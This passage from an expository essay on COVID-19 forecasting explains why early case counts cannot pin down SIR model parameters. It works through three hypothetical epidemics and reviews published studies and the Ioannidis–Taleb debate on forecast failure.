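Noise also makes next-day tests slow to detect a wrong growth rate. Suppose a model's daily growth factor is 3 percent too high and the daily new count varies randomly by about 10 percent around its trend. The average of $k$ next-day misses has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{k}$ percent, so the 3 percent error would be twice the standard error only after about 44 days. A single week-ahead forecast would be 23 percent too high, more than twice the noise, so it could reveal the wrong rate after seven days, even though next-day forecasts give the first results.

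### Three epidemics with the same forecast for tomorrow

Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the SIR model makes the number of infected people grow by a constant factor each day. If authorities report a share $p$ of new infections and $I_0$ people are infected on day 0, then

$$\text{reported new cases on day } t \approx p\,\beta\,I_0\,(1+\beta-\gamma)^t$$

A modeller can learn only the starting level $p\beta I_0$ and the growth rate β − γ from this curve. These depend on four unknowns (β, γ, $p$ and $I_0$), so many combinations of values fit equally well. The number of susceptible people does not appear in the formula, so early case counts contain almost no information about it.

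The table describes three epidemics in a city of a million people. All have 60 reported new cases on day 0 and grow by 20 percent a day.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Removal rate γ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Basic reproduction number $R_0$ | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share of infections reported | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| People infected on day 0 | 200 | 100 | 2,000 |

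The share of the population that is eventually infected, $r$, follows from the final-size equation of the SIR model:

$$1-r = e^{-R_0 r}$$

The left side is the share of people who escape infection. The equation has no simple formula for $r$, but repeated substitution solves it. For $R_0 = 3$, substituting a guess of 0.9 into the right side gives $r$ = 0.933, substituting that value gives 0.939, and the result settles at 0.94. For $R_0 = 1.5$, it settles at 0.58.

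The next table gives the reported new cases, rounded to two significant figures. The calculation moves forward one day at a time, and each susceptible person escapes infection on a given day with probability $e^{-\beta I/n}$.

| Day | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 7 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 14 | 760 | 760 | 700 |
| 21 | 2,700 | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| 28 | 8,800 | 8,300 | 3,800 |
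| 42 | 40,000 | 26,000 | 1,800 |
| Whole epidemic | 940,000 | 580,000 | 94,000 |

Epidemics A and B are still within about 6 percent of each other after four weeks, when about 5 percent of the city has been infected. Two weeks later, A has 50 percent more cases than B. C diverges from the others sooner because it has ten times as many infections for the same number of reported cases, so it runs short of susceptible people earlier.

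For the first two weeks, no realistic next-day test could distinguish the three curves, although their final reported totals differ by up to a factor of ten. Even after the curves separate, a modeller with the wrong parameters could keep next-day errors small by refitting β every day.

Recovery counts would distinguish A from B if they recorded when people stopped being infectious. Official counts usually recorded a different event, such as discharge from hospital, and a patient in isolation may stop infecting others long before discharge.

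### What published models could and could not determine

If β can change from day to day, the curves may never separate. *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) constructs two epidemics with different parameters and a different β for each day, chosen so that their confirmed cases are always identical. Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable because even perfect data on confirmed cases could not determine them. Only outside information could, such as a separate estimate of how many infections go undetected.

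Death counts have the same limitation. *The Ockham's razor applied to COVID-19 model fitting French data* (2020) reproduced the course of deaths in 13 French regions with only two parameters. In that model, daily deaths depend on the number of infected people multiplied by a constant, so doubling the infections and halving the constant gives the same deaths. Forecasting deaths also required predicting another quantity, which reflected the lockdown and people's habits. The study could reconstruct past changes in that quantity but had no way to predict future ones.

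Collecting more kinds of data helps only partly. *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025) analyses a larger model for which new reported infections, hospital admissions and deaths are all known. Five parameters are then identifiable. The rest are identifiable only if the modeller also knows how many people were in each group at the start, which nobody knew for the COVID-19 outbreak.

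*What Can We Estimate From Fatality and Infectious Case Data* fitted SIR models to national data. The fits could not determine the basic reproduction number or the length of the infectious period, but they estimated the timing of the epidemic curve quite precisely. Adding five or ten days of data did not change the estimates for China and South Korea, though both countries had nearly completed their first wave by then.

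Chen, Shi and colleagues (2020) at Peking University found the same contrast with much earlier data. In *Visual Data Analysis and Simulation Prediction for COVID-19*, they fitted an extended SEIR model to confirmed cases in Hubei and published two curves with different parameters. Both matched the early counts and turned at nearly the same time, but their final totals were far apart. In the original Chinese report of February, they warned readers not to let a model's predictions early in an epidemic make them too optimistic or too alarmed.

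New cases peak on day 43 in epidemic A and day 41 in epidemic B, although A infects 360,000 more people. A correct peak date is therefore not much evidence that a projected total is right. The projected peak date is not always reliable either, because new cases in epidemic C peak on day 31.

### Usable forecasts without knowing the parameters

Not being able to identify the parameters does not always spoil a forecast. Hespanha, Chinchilla and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting COVID-19 Cases Based on a Parameter-Varying Stochastic SIR Model*, proved this for a model of daily cases and deaths in which transmission and reporting change over time. Their result covers several kinds of substitution, and the simplest is easy to check. Multiply the population and every group in it by ten, and divide the shares of infections and deaths that are reported by ten. New infections become

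$$\beta\,\frac{(10I)(10S)}{10n} = 10 \times \frac{\beta I S}{n}$$

and a tenth of the reporting share brings the reported count back to where it was. The two versions produce the same cases and deaths on every future day, so a forecaster of reported counts does not have to choose between them.

Epidemics A, B and C remain a problem despite the proof, because they agree only approximately and only at first, so choosing the wrong one eventually ruins the forecast. If C took place in a city of ten million instead of one million, its reported cases would match those of A for the whole epidemic, and mistaking one for the other would not harm the forecast.

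Hespanha and colleagues set the initial reporting rate to 100 percent, although they knew this was wrong, because the forecasts did not depend on the rate's value. As testing expanded, the estimated rate rose above 100 percent, which is impossible for a real reporting rate.

In their model, β and the reporting rates for cases and deaths drift at random from day to day. After the last day of data, the central forecast holds each at its latest level, and the intervals widen to allow for further drift. The group tested the method on 144 countries and regions from March to December 2020. Every Wednesday, they refitted the model using only past data and forecast smoothed daily cases and deaths 7, 14 and 21 days ahead, in more than 4,500 runs.

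Forecasts based on only three weeks of data varied greatly in accuracy, and the intervals became reasonably narrow after four or five weeks. In the regions described, deaths generally fell inside the 95 percent intervals. Cases did so less consistently, with exceptions including California and Texas through most of June, when transmission was picking up again. When the model's parameters were held constant, case numbers fell far outside its intervals wherever there was a second wave.

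These results are encouraging but hard to compare with others, because Hespanha and colleagues judged the forecasts mainly from graphs and did not give average errors, coverage percentages or a comparison with persistence. The forecasts also stopped at three weeks. The results do show that a model can forecast reported counts reasonably well even when its developers know its reporting rate is wrong, so an accurate forecast is poor evidence that the model's parameters are correct.

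### When people act on a projection

A projection can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a model projects that hospitals will overflow, and in response the government closes schools and people stay at home, the hospitals may not overflow. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021) wrote in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* that their forecasts were meant to inform policies that would, with luck, make the forecasts wrong.

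This defence is legitimate, but a modeller could use it to excuse any overestimate. A fairer test is to rerun the model with the measures that were actually taken, keeping the equations and all the original parameters, and compare the result with the outcome. The difference between the original projection and the rerun is due to the changed assumption about measures, and any gap between the rerun and the outcome is due to the model.

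Suppose a modeller believes in epidemic A, but the city is really experiencing B. On day 14 the city introduces restrictions that halve transmission.

| | New cases on day 28 |
|---|---|
| Original projection from A, without restrictions | 8,800 |
| A rerun with transmission halved | 740 |
| What happens (B with transmission halved) | 84 |

The original projection was about 100 times too high. Leaving out the restrictions accounts for a factor of 12, and the wrong parameters account for the remaining factor of 9. The two models were almost indistinguishable before the restrictions, so data from a sudden change in behaviour can help distinguish models when weeks of steady growth did not.

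The test works only if the size of the change comes from independent evidence, such as surveys of how many people each person meets. If the modeller instead estimates the effect of the restrictions from the later case counts, the rerun is fitted to those counts and will match them more easily. Even then, A could match the fall in B's cases, about 10 percent a day, only if transmission stopped altogether.

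Chen, Shi and colleagues at Peking University took a step towards this kind of test. They criticised an SEIR projection that Wu, Leung and Leung published in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2020, which estimated that 75,815 people in Wuhan were infected by 25 January. Chen, Shi and colleagues considered its forecasts about ten times too high, mainly because it left out China's control measures. Their own model added two groups for people in quarantine and let the infection rate fall exponentially. The more pessimistic of their two curves peaked around 10 February and reached 50,000 confirmed cases on 1 March, which they called quite close to the official numbers.

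Hubei had already reported 64,786 cases by late February, although more than 15,000 of these came from the change in case definition. The group also built a different model instead of rerunning the one behind the *Lancet* projection. They fitted its infection rate to data that already reflected the control measures, and singled out the pessimistic curve in a revision of 2 March, when the outcome was known. They also compared an estimate of all infections with a count of confirmed cases. Their result makes it plausible that leaving out the control measures explains much of the error in the *Lancet* projection, but it does not show how much.

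### The dispute over whether forecasting failed

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, blamed the failure on poor data, the assumption that everyone mixes equally, secrecy about methods, groupthink and the tendency of extreme forecasts to get more attention. They also pointed out that small errors in an exponent produce large errors in the result, a problem they considered impossible to fix.

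The June version by Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) includes news reports about a model for Tennessee that projected a need for 15,500 hospital beds and then, within days, a need for 1,232. People cannot have changed their behaviour enough in that time to account for the difference, so most of it must have come from the model or its data. A Massachusetts General Hospital model projected more than 23,000 deaths within a month if Georgia reopened, but 896 people died. Some of that error may have come from assuming that Georgians would resume their old habits, but measuring how much would require rerunning the model with the contacts they actually had.

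The Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection is a weaker example. According to a news report that Ioannidis and colleagues quote, the model projected 350,000 American deaths by the end of June 2020 if states reopened, 233,000 more than if they did not. This implies about 117,000 deaths without reopening. The actual number was 122,700. States reopened to varying degrees, so neither scenario describes what happened. The model probably greatly overestimated the effect of reopening, but its projection without reopening was within 5 percent of the actual number.

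Ioannidis and colleagues also argue that models failed "even in next day death predictions", where long-term chaotic behaviour can't explain the failure. Much of their evidence comes from a test of IHME's intervals by Marchant and colleagues, which two of those colleagues, Cripps and Tanner, co-wrote. The test found a real failure, but it assessed a fitted curve against noisy daily deaths in single states, so it is weak evidence about whether a compartmental model's projected total was right. Chen, Lu and colleagues reported small errors for China, but they were predicting a smoother count for a whole country, which explains much of the difference in accuracy.

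The essay is less dismissive than its title. Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge that one of them had also made failed forecasts, and they commend the groups that published their predictions and data openly. They want forecasters to give full probability distributions and to keep re-evaluating models by their performance. A 2020 blog post about the exchange, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, added "Some" to the essay's title.

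Nassim Taleb (2020), a writer on risk, made the more basic objection that pandemics are "extremely fat tailed", meaning that rare, enormous outbreaks account for a large part of the average harm. He concluded that a single-number forecast of that harm is nearly meaningless and that governments should prepare for the extremes. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), written for the *International Journal of Forecasting*, develops the argument and emphasises that epidemics grow by multiplication. According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considers forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb rejects basing decisions on single values.

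In the journal version, Ioannidis and colleagues reply that serious modellers never rely on single numbers for skewed quantities. They also object that the data behind the fat-tail claim cover only 72 famous outbreaks and leave out a vast number of small ones. They argue that extreme scenarios deserve attention at first but should count for less as data accumulate, and that planners should give the same attention to the extreme harms of long lockdowns.

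Neither Taleb's position nor that of Ioannidis and colleagues makes a next-day record more useful for judging a projected total. If Taleb is right, we can learn almost nothing about the rare event that matters most from a long series of small errors in ordinary weeks. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute the unreliability of early forecasts to bad inputs and assumptions, many of which a next-day test cannot detect.

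### Short-term forecasts and comparisons of policies

In response to the same difficulties, Doornik and colleagues published forecasts that extended no more than seven days ahead and used no model of infection. They issued these about four times a week from mid-March 2020. They split each series of counts into a trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder, and extrapolated these while damping the trend. They wanted to help people plan for the coming days, so that the next reported numbers would not surprise them, and offered the forecasts as a complement to epidemiological models.

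The table compares their forecasts with those of Los Alamos National Laboratory for cumulative counts in six Latin American countries from May to December 2020. The errors are median absolute percentage errors. Both groups gave 80 percent intervals, so about 20 percent of outcomes should have fallen outside them.

| Count and horizon | Error, Los Alamos | Error, Doornik and colleagues | Outside interval, Los Alamos | Outside interval, Doornik and colleagues |
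|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1 day | 0.19% | 0.25% | 43% | 9% |
| Deaths, 7 days | 0.99% | 0.67% | 30% | 17% |
| Cases, 1 day | 0.15% | 0.29% | 30% | 8% |
| Cases, 7 days | 1.20% | 1.01% | 28% | 19% |

Los Alamos was more accurate than Doornik and colleagues one day ahead but less accurate a week ahead. Its next-day intervals were also much too narrow, while theirs were too wide. Los Alamos would have ranked higher on next-day error alone, despite doing worse on every other measure in the table. This may be partly because it ignored the weekly reporting pattern until November. Its forecasts of deaths in Brazil were consistently too low when they started from a Monday and too high when they started from a Thursday.

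Doornik and colleagues concluded that "we cannot forecast as far ahead as we think we can". They found that IHME's forecasts of deaths in Brazil and the United Kingdom, and Los Alamos's for Brazil, had missed the outcomes by much more than the stated intervals allowed.

However, a method that only extrapolates counts cannot estimate what would happen if a government lifted a lockdown, because it does not represent the lockdown. Many modellers defend compartmental projections as a way to make such estimates. In their Chinese report, Chen, Shi and colleagues wrote that their predicted peak date was only a rough guide, but that comparing different settings of the model could still help the government. In their simulations, starting quarantine two days earlier or later changed the number of infections by almost a factor of two. Ending quarantine completely at the peak could produce a second peak,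 while partly relaxing it added only a few cases.

Such comparisons can be correct even when the forecasts are wrong. A model that overestimates infections by the same factor under every policy still ranks the policies correctly. But the comparison may depend on parameters that early data do not determine. For example, halving transmission lowers a reproduction number of 3 to 1.5, so the epidemic continues to grow, but lowers a reproduction number of 1.5 to 0.75, so the epidemic dies out. The restrictions help in both cases, but a government needs to know whether they are enough to stop the epidemic from growing. Before relying on a comparison, it should therefore check whether the answer is the same for all the parameter values that fit the data.

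### Daily forecasts that flag a new trend

Some purposes require forecasts only a day or two ahead. Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Daily Forecasting of Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease with Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, used next-day forecasts to detect when an epidemic had changed course. They built a model with 25 groups for each of the 15 largest US metropolitan areas and refitted it every day to all new cases reported since 21 January 2020. Their Bayesian method produces many sets of parameter values, with better-fitting sets appearing more often. The spread of the resulting forecasts, plus an allowance for reporting noise, gives a 95 percent interval for the next day's new cases.

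If the model is right, a count should exceed the upper limit on at most 2.5 percent of days, and the probability of two such days in a row should be 0.025², or about 0.0006. Lin and colleagues therefore treated two consecutive counts above the interval as a sign that transmission had increased beyond what the model could explain.

Phoenix had nine of these signals, several of them before the rapid growth of June. To explain them, the group added a second period of social distancing to the model. The best estimate was that people began to relax around 24 May, and that the share keeping their distance fell from about 49 to 38 percent. Eight of the nine signals came after that date, the first on 2 June.

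Houston, Miami, San Francisco and Seattle also showed a similar relaxation of distancing, and the method produced signals in all four. It also produced signals in one of four areas where distancing seemed to have continued. It produced no signals in New York.

Even a perfect model would produce about one false alarm across 15 areas and 100 days if daily noise were independent, as the group assumed. Weekly reporting patterns probably make false alarms more common, because testing can be high on two consecutive weekdays.

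This use does not require the model to have the right parameters. Lin and colleagues report that their adjustable parameters had well-defined best values, but they had fixed 14 others in advance and had no mathematical proof that the data could identify the adjustable ones. A wrong infectious period would matter a great deal for the projected size of the epidemic but much less for the alarm, provided that the model can follow the existing trend and its intervals reflect the actual noise.

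The method's main limitation is delay. Lin and colleagues point out that it cannot detect a new trend until enough evidence has accumulated, because reported cases lag behind infections. In Phoenix, the first signal after the estimated start of the relaxation came nine days later.
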